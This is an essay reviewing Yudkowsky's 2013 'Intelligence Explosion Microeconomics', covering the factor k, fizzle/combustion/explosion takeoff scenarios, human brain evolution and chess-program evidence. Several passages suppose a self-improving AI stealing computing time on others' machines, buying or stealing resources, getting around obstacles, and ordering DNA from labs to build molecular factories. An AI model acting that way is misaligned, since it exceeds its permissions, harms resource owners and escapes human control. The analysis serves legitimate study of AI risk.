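# Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) and the returns on cognitive reinvestment

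## The question the report asked and three answers to it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that can design better machines far surpass human intelligence. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, proposed the idea in 1965, and researchers have argued ever since over whether it would happen. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, tried to make the debate quantitative. He asked how much thinking ability a mind gains when it uses the ability it already has to improve itself or build a successor, and he called these gains returns on cognitive reinvestment. If the returns are poor, self-improving AI stalls, but if they are large and come quickly, AI could go from roughly human to vastly superhuman before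 people had time to react, a scenario called a hard takeoff or, informally, FOOM. MIRI, in *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*, presented the 93-page report as one of the open problems of its research programme.

### Good's argument and the missing models

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. That conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. Suppose the first machine adds ten points to its own ability, its successor adds five, and the one after that two and a half. Every machine in the line builds a better one, but the total gain never exceeds twenty points. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the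 missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which is that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

Yudkowsky had already debated this question in 2008 with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and then his co-blogger. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky's central idea was that every process that had so far produced clever designs had left its own workings almost unchanged. Natural selection produced cats, which did not redesign it, and people developed science with the same brain architecture that the first farmers had. An AI that rewrote its own code would have no such fixed part. He compared the change to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, the graph of distance against time is a straight line, but if the speed rises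 in proportion to the distance already covered, the graph becomes an exponential. He expected the curve for a self-improving AI to be flat below some threshold of ability and explosive above it.

Hanson thought economists already had well-tested categories for studying what speeds up growth, and that Yudkowsky was passing over them in favour of new ones that nobody had tried on a real problem. The two met again in 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, to debate whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) gives Hanson's count of the votes as 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky before the debate and 33 to 32 for Hanson after it. The total fell by twenty, so the debate's main effect may have been to make people less sure.

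Between those two debates and the 2013 report, there was still very little mathematics to argue about. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had looked for some in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), which separated nine meanings of "technological singularity". He found many equations for accelerating change, in which technology and the economy grow faster and faster, but reported a "notable lack of models" of Good's intelligence explosion. He suspected that modelling the explosion was both the most important problem in the field and the hardest, because it seemed to require some way of bounding what superhuman minds could do.

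The distinction matters because a model can produce very fast growth without any mind smarter than a human's. In Hanson's 1998 model, computers become able to do the work of skilled people, firms can add workers as fast as they can add machines, and the world economy doubles in months. In an older model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, which Sandberg also reviews, AI systems join the community of computer scientists. The larger community makes computers cheaper at a faster rate, cheaper computers enlarge the community again, and in one worked case its size becomes infinite in under five years. In both models, growth comes from adding workers of roughly the present kind. Yudkowsky wanted to know what happens when workers get smarter and use their greater intelligence to produce even smarter workers.

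### The factor k

Yudkowsky used an example from nuclear physics to show what kind of quantity would settle the matter. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago set off the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction. A neutron that strikes a uranium atom can split it, which releases more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. Yudkowsky uses k to mean how much new improvement each unit of improvement produces, so the line of machines that gained ten points, then five, then two and a half had a k of one half.

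Fermi's pile ran at k = 1.0006. At that value the number of neutrons takes roughly 1,150 generations to double, so the doubling time depends on how long a generation lasts. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, are released as the atom splits, and their generations last less than a ten-thousandth of a second. About 0.6 per cent are released later, when the fragments of the split atom decay. With prompt neutrons alone, the pile would have had a k of only 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. The delayed neutrons raised k above 1, and because the reaction had to wait for them, it doubled only every two minutes. Fermi let it run for twenty-eight minutes, or fourteen doublings, and shut it down. If prompt neutrons alone had produced the same k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second and completed fourteen doublings in a second and a half.

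Two piles with the same k can therefore differ about a thousandfold in speed. In AI, the counterpart of a delayed neutron is an improvement that has to wait for something slow, such as a new chip factory. The counterpart of a prompt neutron is an improvement the system can reinvest at once, such as a better version of its own code. Yudkowsky also pointed out that Fermi could calculate beforehand when the pile would go critical because he understood the atoms in it, whereas somebody who had only watched the neutron counter and extrapolated the curve would have had no warning. Nobody understands thinking as well as Fermi understood uranium, so Yudkowsky hoped only for rough answers, such as whether k for self-improving AI would be above or below 1.

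The comparison has limits, and Yudkowsky said he was not arguing from analogy. In a pile of fixed design k is constant, but an AI's k might start above 1 and fall below it as the easy improvements ran out. A pile also cannot resist the insertion of a neutron-absorbing rod, whereas an AI with goals might get around an obstacle, or buy or steal what it lacked. It would have to choose between more hardware, faster hardware and better algorithms, and would put its effort where the return was highest. Microeconomics is the study of that kind of behaviour in people and firms, which is why the word appears in the report's title.

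Yudkowsky also narrowed the question to how fast a rational agent could improve if it tried its hardest and met only the obstacles that already existed. He left out whether governments would step in and whether an AI might prefer to grow slowly. He reasoned that there is little point in designing an AI to hold itself back if it could not have grown quickly anyway.

### Fizzle, combustion, explosion

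He then set out three positions, which he described as points on a spectrum. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1. On this view, most interesting problems amount to a search through possibilities whose number grows exponentially, so each further step of progress takes a multiple of the effort of the one before, and the easy discoveries are made first. If an AI puts an amount of work w into improving itself, it gets back only the logarithm of w. When it adds that gain to its effort and tries again, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the sequence runs 6.908, 6.915, 6.915, so almost all of the gain comes in the first round. Yudkowsky imagined a world in which engineers can build an artificial version of the mathematician John von Neumann but find it not worth the money, because a million of them accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

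This has some support outside computer science. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, according to which the total of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of the investment in science. The formula itself is less secure. When Yudkowsky announced the work on the discussion site LessWrong in *New report*, one reader pointed out that the series in the version then posted broke down after a few terms, and asked what units of cognitive work it assumed. The published series does converge, but partly because each round starts from the original w plus only the latest gain, dropping the earlier ones. If the AI kept them all, 1,000 would become 1,006.9, then 1,013.8, then 1,020.7. Progress would be slow, and slowing in percentage terms, but it would not stop. Logarithmic returns are enough to rule out an explosion, but a complete standstill also requires the assumption that earlier gains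 are lost.

In the "intelligence combustion" view, k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. That economy is full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover, yet it has grown at a roughly steady exponential rate for decades. AI systems join it and gradually take over its mental work. Growth speeds up, perhaps until output doubles in a month to a year, but no single AI contributes more than a small fraction of the total. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

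Hanson's best evidence in 2008 was the career of Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he assembled a team to do that. By 1968 they were demonstrating the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. If any small group could pull ahead of the world by using its tools to improve its tools, this one should have, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that a few key insights are seldom enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which build up across a large community of makers and users. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he added that dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but growth has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and each time the gains spread more evenly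 than before. On that record, one more new factor, even a mind that can edit itself, is unlikely to cause a fourth jump of the kind Yudkowsky described.

Yudkowsky answered that the Engelbart case was never a complete feedback loop, because better tools made the team somewhat more productive but did not improve the brains using them. He also objected that Hanson's picture of the future included more minds but not faster, larger or better-designed ones, which Yudkowsky expected to be worth more than extra minds. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean calling it negligible. That is a fair defence of the model, but it leaves open how large the missing factor would be.

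The third position, the "intelligence explosion" in the strict sense, has k well above 1 and quick returns. Humans have never been able to reinvest the gains from agriculture, science or computing in bigger brains or faster neurons, but an AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself. Yudkowsky also thought that human evolution showed no sign of intelligence becoming steeply harder to improve. His AI starts with whatever it can use immediately, rewriting its software and renting or stealing time on other people's machines, because small returns that come quickly can compound to more than large ones that come late. An investment that multiplies a stake by 1.001 every hour will, with continual reinvestment, multiply it more than 6,000 times in a year, against 100 times for an investment that pays a hundredfold once a year. He acknowledged the scenario's weak point, which is that rewriting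 code must reach a limit somewhere. The scenario works only if the AI becomes clever enough to find its next source of gains before it reaches that limit.

### One project or the whole economy

Combustion and explosion differ in speed and in who ends up ahead. In a local takeoff, one project leaves the rest behind. In a global takeoff, many AI systems advance together by sharing improvements. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what determines which kind of takeoff occurs. In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between competitors, including information leaks and shared standards, which both narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input, which was one of the factors he weighed most heavily.

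In Yudkowsky's conditions for an extremely local takeoff, AI systems differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to the others. There are few leading projects, and they keep their research secret. One of them gets past k = 1 through an algorithmic advance that no other project has. Its AI can spread over more hardware and still act as a single agent, and its abilities rise sharply near the end, so that a seven-day lead becomes insurmountable. At the other extreme, there are many projects, and their systems are similar enough to trade code and knowledge. Most of the improvement in any one AI then comes from outside it. Inventors earn more by selling an advance than by keeping it to themselves, and large minds split into parts with their own goals. Those who fall behind catch up easily by importing knowledge that others have already developed, as China was doing when Yudkowsky wrote,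 growing at about 8 per cent a year to Australia's 3.

Yudkowsky leaned towards the local outcome, chiefly because he expected high returns. Arithmetic supports the connection, since a given lead is worth more when ability grows faster. If ability doubles once a year, a lead of seven days is worth about 1 per cent. If it doubles every day, the same lead is worth a factor of 128. He conceded that chess programs had improved faster once their programmers began publishing the code, and that this had moved him some way towards Hanson's view. He also did not think a global takeoff would necessarily be better for people. Human brains cannot install a new algorithm, so humanity might be left out while the AI systems traded among themselves.

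### The protein-folding route

A very intelligent AI would still need some way to act on the physical world. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI first solves protein structure prediction, the problem of working out a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence. It then emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which promised delivery within seventy-two hours. It uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories, which it uses to build faster processors. Several readers of Yudkowsky's announcement doubted the first step, arguing that protein folding in general belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Others answered that nature folds proteins all the time, and that an AI could avoid the hard cases.

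The second group turned out to be right. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the company DeepMind, took part in a blind test against newly measured structures, and for about two thirds of the targets its predictions were roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements. Computation did solve the problem, as the scenario required, but the solution came before a general, self-improving AI, not after it. AlphaFold was a specialised program that human researchers designed and trained on structures biologists had spent decades measuring. It did not improve itself, and solving the problem gave it no power over anything. DeepMind's lead did not grow into dominance either. Within a year the company had released its code, and a university group had published a program that came close to matching it.

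The later steps of the route require finding proteins that will do given jobs, which is harder than predicting the shape of a given protein. A molecular factory would need many such proteins working together in sequence. AlphaFold's success is no evidence that an AI could design such a factory, or that the first attempts would work once a laboratory had made them, but it does not show the opposite either. Yudkowsky offered proteins as one example of a route, and expected that a superintelligence might well find a better one.

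### What Yudkowsky asked others to do

Yudkowsky thought the three positions, as argued so far, could not settle anything because too much of the reasoning was unstated. He proposed three steps. The first was to write down each position separately as a set of growth curves relating inputs (computing power, research effort, years of natural selection) to outputs. Its holder would also have to say which curves the historical record rules out, and why. The second was to bring all the positions into one framework, with a table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which observations count against which assumptions. The third and most ambitious was to start with a range of models wide enough to include something like the truth, give more weight to the simpler ones, update the whole set on the historical record, and see what the surviving models predict. He warned against picking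 the single curve that fits best, because nobody knows enough to justify that choice.

Yudkowsky guessed that the whole programme would take at least a doctoral thesis, and even then he expected only a few crude yes-or-no answers. In his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, he had already doubted that any mathematics could predict the path of recursive self-improvement in numbers, given all its jumps and bottlenecks. He said he expected the answer to be FOOM, and that a good model showing the opposite would be far more valuable to him because it would change what he did.

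Yudkowsky particularly wanted to know whether an AI well below human level could start an intelligence explosion. Good had assumed a machine superior to people in everything. Yudkowsky thought this was far more than necessary, since natural selection had produced human beings without foresight. He guessed that the starting point lay well above a program that merely makes other programs run faster, and well below many copies of John von Neumann running at high speed. He admitted that it might be higher, since mice would do no better than chance at redesigning mice.

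He also asked how steep the improvement curve would be near human level, because this determines whether the world has any time to respond once everyone can see what is happening. Whether early growth would be smooth or jerky affects how far people can trust a system that is currently improving slowly. He also asked whether the process would be local or global, but said he was less curious about this because he meant to try for a local takeoff with a safe AI either way.

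Yudkowsky argued that no model could predict when such an AI would arrive, because the date depends on too many unknowns. The roboticist Hans Moravec had forecast human-level machines from the growth of computing power. In 2008, computers reached the level he had called for, ahead of his schedule, but the machines did not appear. Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman, a colleague in these debates, were still trying to work out why their median estimates differed by forty-five years.

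## What human evolution shows about returns on intelligence

Yudkowsky based his main argument for large returns on human evolution, the only known case in which ape-level minds became human ones. Natural selection worked on ancestral brains from outside, through random mutation, the reshuffling of genes in sex, and differences in numbers of offspring. These methods didn't change along the way, so the fossil record gives a rough curve of how much intelligence resulted from a given amount of effort. Yudkowsky read that curve as a straight line or slightly better. An AI that used its added intelligence to increase the effort would climb the same curve faster and faster, but only if the curve didn't flatten out. His evidence that it hadn't was the size of the brain and the time it took to evolve.

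### Why a more efficient brain grew bigger

The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a unit of that energy would produce more surviving offspring in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favour individuals that moved it there. But the more energy an organ already has, the less an extra unit helps. Selection should therefore stop shifting energy between organs when an extra unit would add about as many surviving offspring in one organ as in any other.

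Now suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work using only 19 per cent of the body's energy. If the animal already thinks well enough to catch deer, and thinking better would catch no more, the saved energy goes elsewhere and the brain shrinks. The brain also shrinks if extra neurons improve thinking very little. The brains of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concluded that better wiring had made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, for example, people may spend more on lighting because the same money now buys more light.

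The fourfold growth in brain size shows little about how intelligence grows with size alone, as Yudkowsky stressed when he announced the work, because the brain's wiring also improved over those millions of years. He thought the wiring mattered more. Selection can change an organ's size quickly, so humans would have appeared sooner if a scaled-up ape brain had been enough. The correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ in living people doesn't settle the matter either, because childhood nutrition could affect both. The extinct species *Homo floresiensis* fits his emphasis on wiring. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024), it made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, no bigger than that of the ape-like *Australopithecus*.

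Yudkowsky concluded that getting from *Australopithecus* to modern humans did not take a hundredfold larger brain, which counts against any model in which each step in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power. This is evidence against the "fizzle" position, but only up to the human level. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now, and *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) describes a recent decrease in the brain size of *Homo sapiens*. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, a shrinking brain suggests that the returns on extra brain tissue have fallen, and he allowed that they might have levelled off very recently.

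The argument also assumes that brains grew because intelligence brought greater benefits, but they may have grown because energy became easier to get. According to the "expensive tissue hypothesis", a richer diet let the gut shrink, which freed energy for a larger brain. *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* (2025) adds that *Homo erectus*, which appeared about two million years ago, had a larger body and used more energy each day than earlier hominins, so the total energy budget was growing. Neither point eliminates the return on intelligence, since richer food required more complex foraging. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026) revises the hypothesis into a loop in which Stone Age culture improved the diet and the better diet supported the brain. Still, part of the growth that Yudkowsky attributed to better wiring may have come from easier access to energy.

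*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) raises a more basic difficulty. In its model, simulated females divide their energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain learns skills, which bring in energy. Selection acts directly only on fertility, and the large brain evolves as a by-product. Brains and bodies reach human size when about 60 per cent of the challenges are ecological (such as finding food alone), 30 per cent are cooperative and 10 per cent are contests between groups. Evolution in the model can follow only the combinations of traits that development allows, and it stops at the best point on that path, which need not be where every organ gives an equal return. If real evolution works like this, brain size is a poor measure of what extra thinking was worth. However, the human case in the model uses weakly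 diminishing returns to learning, which is the kind Yudkowsky's argument depends on. The modellers chose this setting and checked it against fossils, but nobody has measured it directly.

### The time it took

Yudkowsky wrote that *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took 1.8 million years to evolve into *Homo sapiens*. If improving a brain had become ten times harder at each stage, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. He acknowledged that these are just three named points on the record and that nobody knows whether the steps between them are equal, but he replied that tools, campfires, throats shaped for speech and brain sizes all seem to have advanced at a steady or rising pace. He also argued that if progress had become much harder, other species would have caught up while the leader struggled. Instead, chimpanzees have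 fallen further and further behind humans. He contrasted this with poison, which millions of species have evolved without any one of them pulling far ahead of the others.

Recent fossil work supports Yudkowsky on the direction of the trend. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls, repeating the analysis over 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree to allow for uncertain dates, body weights and relationships. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. A 2019 comparison of growth models, *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, also favoured acceleration. Whether the growth was smooth is disputed. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports a rise from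 roughly 350 to 1,499 millilitres over seven million years, but with long periods of no change. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) finds that australopithecines fit the usual ape relationship between brain and body size, with a steep upturn only when *Homo* appeared about 2.5 million years ago. Either pattern is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument. A long slowdown would weaken it, but apart from the late shrinkage none of these studies reports one.

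Faster growth doesn't mean that returns were rising, because selection for intelligence may have become stronger. As hominins did more with their brains, their competition depended more on intelligence and less on teeth or muscle. If selection on intelligence was a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, the last 1.8 million years could contain as much of it as all the time before, and each unit of selection could have produced a much smaller gain. Yudkowsky accepted that selection had probably intensified, but he thought the mathematics of mutation limited how much this could hide diminishing returns.

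If carriers of a new mutation have on average 1 + s times as many children as everyone else, the mutation has about a 2s chance of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* applies these formulas to a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 100,000. The mutation has a 6 per cent chance of spreading, which would take 2 × 11.51 / 0.03, or about 768 generations. The 2s rule is an approximation for small advantages and large populations, but a fuller formula in a reader's comment on *seq rerun evolutions are stupid but work anyways* gives nearly the same chance, 5.8 per cent. The table shows the effect of smaller advantages, assuming 25 years per generation.

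| Advantage s | Chance of spreading | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6% | 768 | 19,000 |
| 0.003 | 0.6% | 7,675 | 192,000 |
| 0.0003 | 0.06% | 76,753 | 1.9 million |

At the smallest of these advantages, a single mutation would take longer to spread through the population than the time from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. A mutation with a tenth of the advantage also has a tenth of the chance of spreading, so the same supply of mutations yields a hundredth of the total gain. It is therefore hard to reconcile a large change in minds and intense selection with mutations that each gave very little advantage.

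The limit is looser than Yudkowsky made it sound. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold fall in the value of each mutation would leave the pace of progress unchanged if helpful mutations became a hundred times more common. The formulas also measure numbers of children, which may not track thinking ability. For example, if everyone wants to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverest, a tiny mental advantage brings a large reproductive advantage. Yudkowsky conceded that such returns would not help an AI working on protein folding, where being slightly better brings no disproportionate reward. The same caveat applies if brains grew through a contest of alliances and deception within groups, as the "Machiavellian-intelligence hypothesis" holds, since that contest also rewards being cleverer than one's neighbours.

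Despite intense selection, human brains look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains because complex machinery has to evolve in sequence. If gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage only in animals that have gene A, and 1 per cent of the population has A, then B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. A has to become common before B has much chance of spreading. Stronger selection can spread many independent improvements at once, but it can't quickly build a new organ out of parts that depend on each other. A few hundred thousand generations were enough to enlarge and adjust the existing brain.

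### Language and culture as a gain made once

The most serious objection is that individual brainpower may explain little of why humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't. There are also far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can pass on what they know. If most of the difference comes from language, and a species can acquire language only once, then bigger brains or better algorithms need not give an AI a comparable advantage over humans.

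Quintin Pope estimates in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution, even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns reaches the next. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while its genes go through one round of selection. The exact figure depends on treating a moment's learning in one brain as equal to a generation's change in a gene pool, but even a much smaller figure would explain a sudden rise in human power without a sudden improvement in brains. An AI trained on human writing already has the gain from culture, so it can't make that gain again.

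Yudkowsky answered the objection by arguing that communication is of limited use without intelligence, since chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. He added that humans may have only just crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge. They lose most of what they know when they die and teach the rest slowly through speech, while AI systems could copy whole skills or run thousands of copies of one Einstein. He then raised a counterargument, that going from no sharing to 1 per cent sharing might matter more than going from 1 per cent to 99. A thousand people who share a little could outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share perfectly might still lose to a hundred million who share a little. He responded that the printing press only improved an existing ability to pass on knowledge, yet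 the industrial revolution followed it.

Yudkowsky gave less weight to a second supposed threshold, the ability to think about anything at all. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, minds that reach the human level have no further generality to gain. The idea resembles the result that any computer above a low level of complexity can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. But being able to imitate a mind in principle doesn't give anyone that mind's grasp of a subject. Yudkowsky pointed out that an immortal person with endless paper could simulate John von Neumann by hand without coming to understand linear algebra.

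Yudkowsky concluded that hominins probably had crossed thresholds, but that such a young species was unlikely to be 99 per cent of the way over them, and that it would be very surprising if none lay ahead. Humans can't add hardware to their brains, rewrite their own code or carry out billions of steps without error. These limits are good reasons to expect room above the human level, but they come from comparing brains with computers, and we can't tell from evolution how much such abilities would be worth. Yudkowsky acknowledged that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

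*Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a blog post from the week of the report's release, also objected that Yudkowsky treated human researchers as a constant. Education, computers and the internet had made them much more capable over the previous century without any change in their DNA. If that counts as improving minds, people have been reinvesting in their own thinking for a long time without an explosion. Yudkowsky's answer about Engelbart's team, that better tools leave the brain itself unchanged, would apply here too. But the fossils can't show how much changing the brain matters by itself, because language and toolmaking were probably developing while brains grew. Püschel and colleagues consider their accelerating trend consistent with feedback between brain size and culture, technology, language or social life.

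### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, accepted that humans had pulled away from chimpanzees abruptly but denied that AI would advance in the same way. He argued that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to produce science or technology. Chimpanzees did well by being good at other things, so a small change might have made them far better at building on one another's knowledge, but evolution has no foresight to guide it towards such a change. Selection also works mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even when the group gains a great deal. AI developers, by contrast, want useful machines from the start and will take any easy improvement as soon as they find it, so Christiano expected AI's usefulness to rise smoothly.

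This objection applies to the size of returns as well as their smoothness. If the human leap was easy because evolution had missed a simple improvement for millions of years, its speed is weak evidence about the gains left to engineers who have been looking for them all along.

Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that human evolution is still evidence about the possible designs for minds. Whatever traits natural selection favored, a modest number of genetic changes turned an ape into an animal that could build nuclear reactors, so some small design changes can greatly broaden a mind's abilities, and developers might come across one. He granted that generality might first appear in AI systems less sophisticated than a chimpanzee, but he didn't think that guaranteed years of gradual economic change before something much stronger arrived. His answer shows that a sharp jump is possible, but not that developers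 would miss the easy improvement for long enough that finding it would cause one.

Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, split Christiano's argument into two claims. He gave a 50 per cent probability to the first, that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only 30 per cent to the second, that people will always pursue every simple and powerful improvement to AI. On the first, he noted that culture may become useful suddenly, since raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the number of times it is likely to be passed on before an animal copies it wrongly. On the second, he pointed to the years in which most AI researchers dismissed neural networks. He found Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing, and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He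 added that Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected much faster change than most people did.

### From natural selection to engineering

Even if we knew exactly how hard intelligence was to evolve, we would still have to work out what that implies about how hard it is to build. The evolutionary record is also biased, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study it. Some step may have been so improbable that almost every other planet failed. On this problem, Yudkowsky relied on a 2012 analysis by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which drew on earlier work by Hanson. If many burglars each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes more than five hours on average, nearly all of them will fail. But among the few who finish, a lock that normally averages a hundred hours will have taken no longer on average than one that normally averages ten.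 Likewise, on a planet where intelligence evolved, the hard steps should be spread roughly evenly across its history, however hard each one was.

Life has existed for billions of years, so the few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are too short to contain a very hard step. Even the fifty million years since humanity's mouse-like ancestors probably don't contain one. The late stages were therefore about as easy as they look, which protects the argument from timing. A very hard step could still lie earlier, perhaps between spiders and lizards, and Yudkowsky thought an AI project might get stuck at the corresponding point. He had little confidence in that forecast, because what is hard for evolution may be easy for an engineer. For example, evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, mostly in molecular machinery, because half a wheel is useless,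 while an engineer can picture the whole wheel before making any of it.

Yudkowsky expected engineers to find each stage easier than natural selection had. A programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Evolution has a head start of hundreds of millions of years, but it takes 875 generations to spread a mutation with a 3 per cent fitness advantage through half a million animals. He also expected the late stages to be easier than the early ones for engineers, as they had been for evolution. If it took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if reaching the human level took another ninety, since *Homo erectus* and modern humans share most of their brain structures. He admitted that difficulty could change from stage to stage differently for engineers than for evolution, so engineers might not find the last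 stage easy.

AI's development since then has made the comparison harder to use. Companies trained systems on human writing instead of building a mouse, then an ape, then *Homo erectus*, and those systems could write computer code while lacking abilities that any ape has. Yudkowsky had allowed for this possibility in 2013, when he said that an unexpectedly long final stage would suggest that somebody had matched *Homo erectus* on most tasks without building anything like its brain. Engineers have also given up some of the foresight that he counted as their advantage. As Ngo points out, people now choose the general design and the training task, and an automatic process makes the detailed adjustments, which its users understand poorly. That process is far faster than natural selection, but it can select for what is easy to measure over what its designers want, repeating the kind of oversight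 that Christiano attributed to evolution.

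## What chess programs and computing trends show

Chess programs are better evidence than fossils in one respect, because people recorded both how much computing power the programs used and how well they played. Yudkowsky found evidence in those records for both sides of the debate. Skill is usually measured by Elo rating, which depends only on results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

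To look one level further ahead, a chess program has to examine every reply to every position it has already reached. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate that this takes about six times the computing speed. In experiments from the 1970s, each extra level added around 200 Elo points to weaker programs and less to stronger ones. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produces roughly linear gains in rating, or slightly worse. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) reports much the same dependence on computing in Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration as well as chess, and warns that further progress is becoming hard to afford as the growth of computing power slows.

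In early 2018 CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, used the chess record to dispute Good's claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Chess programs' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computers and algorithms both improved exponentially. CITP argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of that intelligence, which is barely faster than linear growth. CITP granted that nobody knows whether machine design is like chess, but found the resemblance very plausible.

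The conclusion depends on how a machine's skill affects its further growth. In CITP's equation, skill sets the amount of intelligence added each year. If skill instead sets the percentage by which computing power grows, and is still the logarithm of computing power, as in chess, then it grows in proportion to itself. Skill rises exponentially, and computing power rises faster still. Chess ratings can't settle which equation is right, because a high rating doesn't help anyone build a computer. Grace makes the related point that when progress slows on one measure, it always accelerates on some other, so studies of self-improvement should probably measure output in the same units as input. Elo points don't meet that standard, and they are a poor measure of power in the world, since a hundred extra points might be worthless to an engineer but decisive in a winner-takes-all contest.

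Yudkowsky's evidence on the other side was the improvement in chess software. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* records that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. Yudkowsky put Deep Blue's rating at about 2,700 and its speed at 11.8 billion floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic) a second. Deep Rybka 3, a program from 2008, was rated 3,202 on a desktop computer that, he wrote, did 2.4 billion. On those figures, Rybka would score about 95 per cent of the points against Deep Blue while using a fifth of the computing power.

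Yudkowsky's operation counts are unreliable. The figure of 2.4 billion is almost certainly the clock speed of Rybka's test machine, which Grace lists as a 2.4-gigahertz Q6600. That processor has four cores, each capable of four floating-point operations per clock cycle, so its peak is about 38 billion a second, three times Deep Blue's figure. But Deep Blue's figure covers only its general-purpose processors. Most of its chess computation ran on 480 custom chips, which together examined up to 200 million positions a second, far more than any desktop program of 2008 could. So Rybka did play better with much less searching, but Yudkowsky's numbers don't show how large its advantage was. The ratings are also only loosely comparable. Deep Blue played a handful of public games, nearly all against Kasparov, while Rybka's rating came from over a thousand. The Swedish association that published Rybka's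 rating had also just switched to faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points.

Grace's data also weaken a point Yudkowsky had conceded to Hanson, that chess programs improved faster once programmers began sharing code. The ratings show decades of steady progress, one large jump when Rybka 3 appeared, and then almost no improvement. The developer of Houdini, the top program in 2013, did credit open-source engines with much of its strength.

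### Moore's law folded in

Moore's law, in its popular form, is the observation that computing power doubles about every eighteen months. Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart kept the same doubling time even past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the law going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, since engineers make chips improve and faster engineers should therefore make them improve faster.

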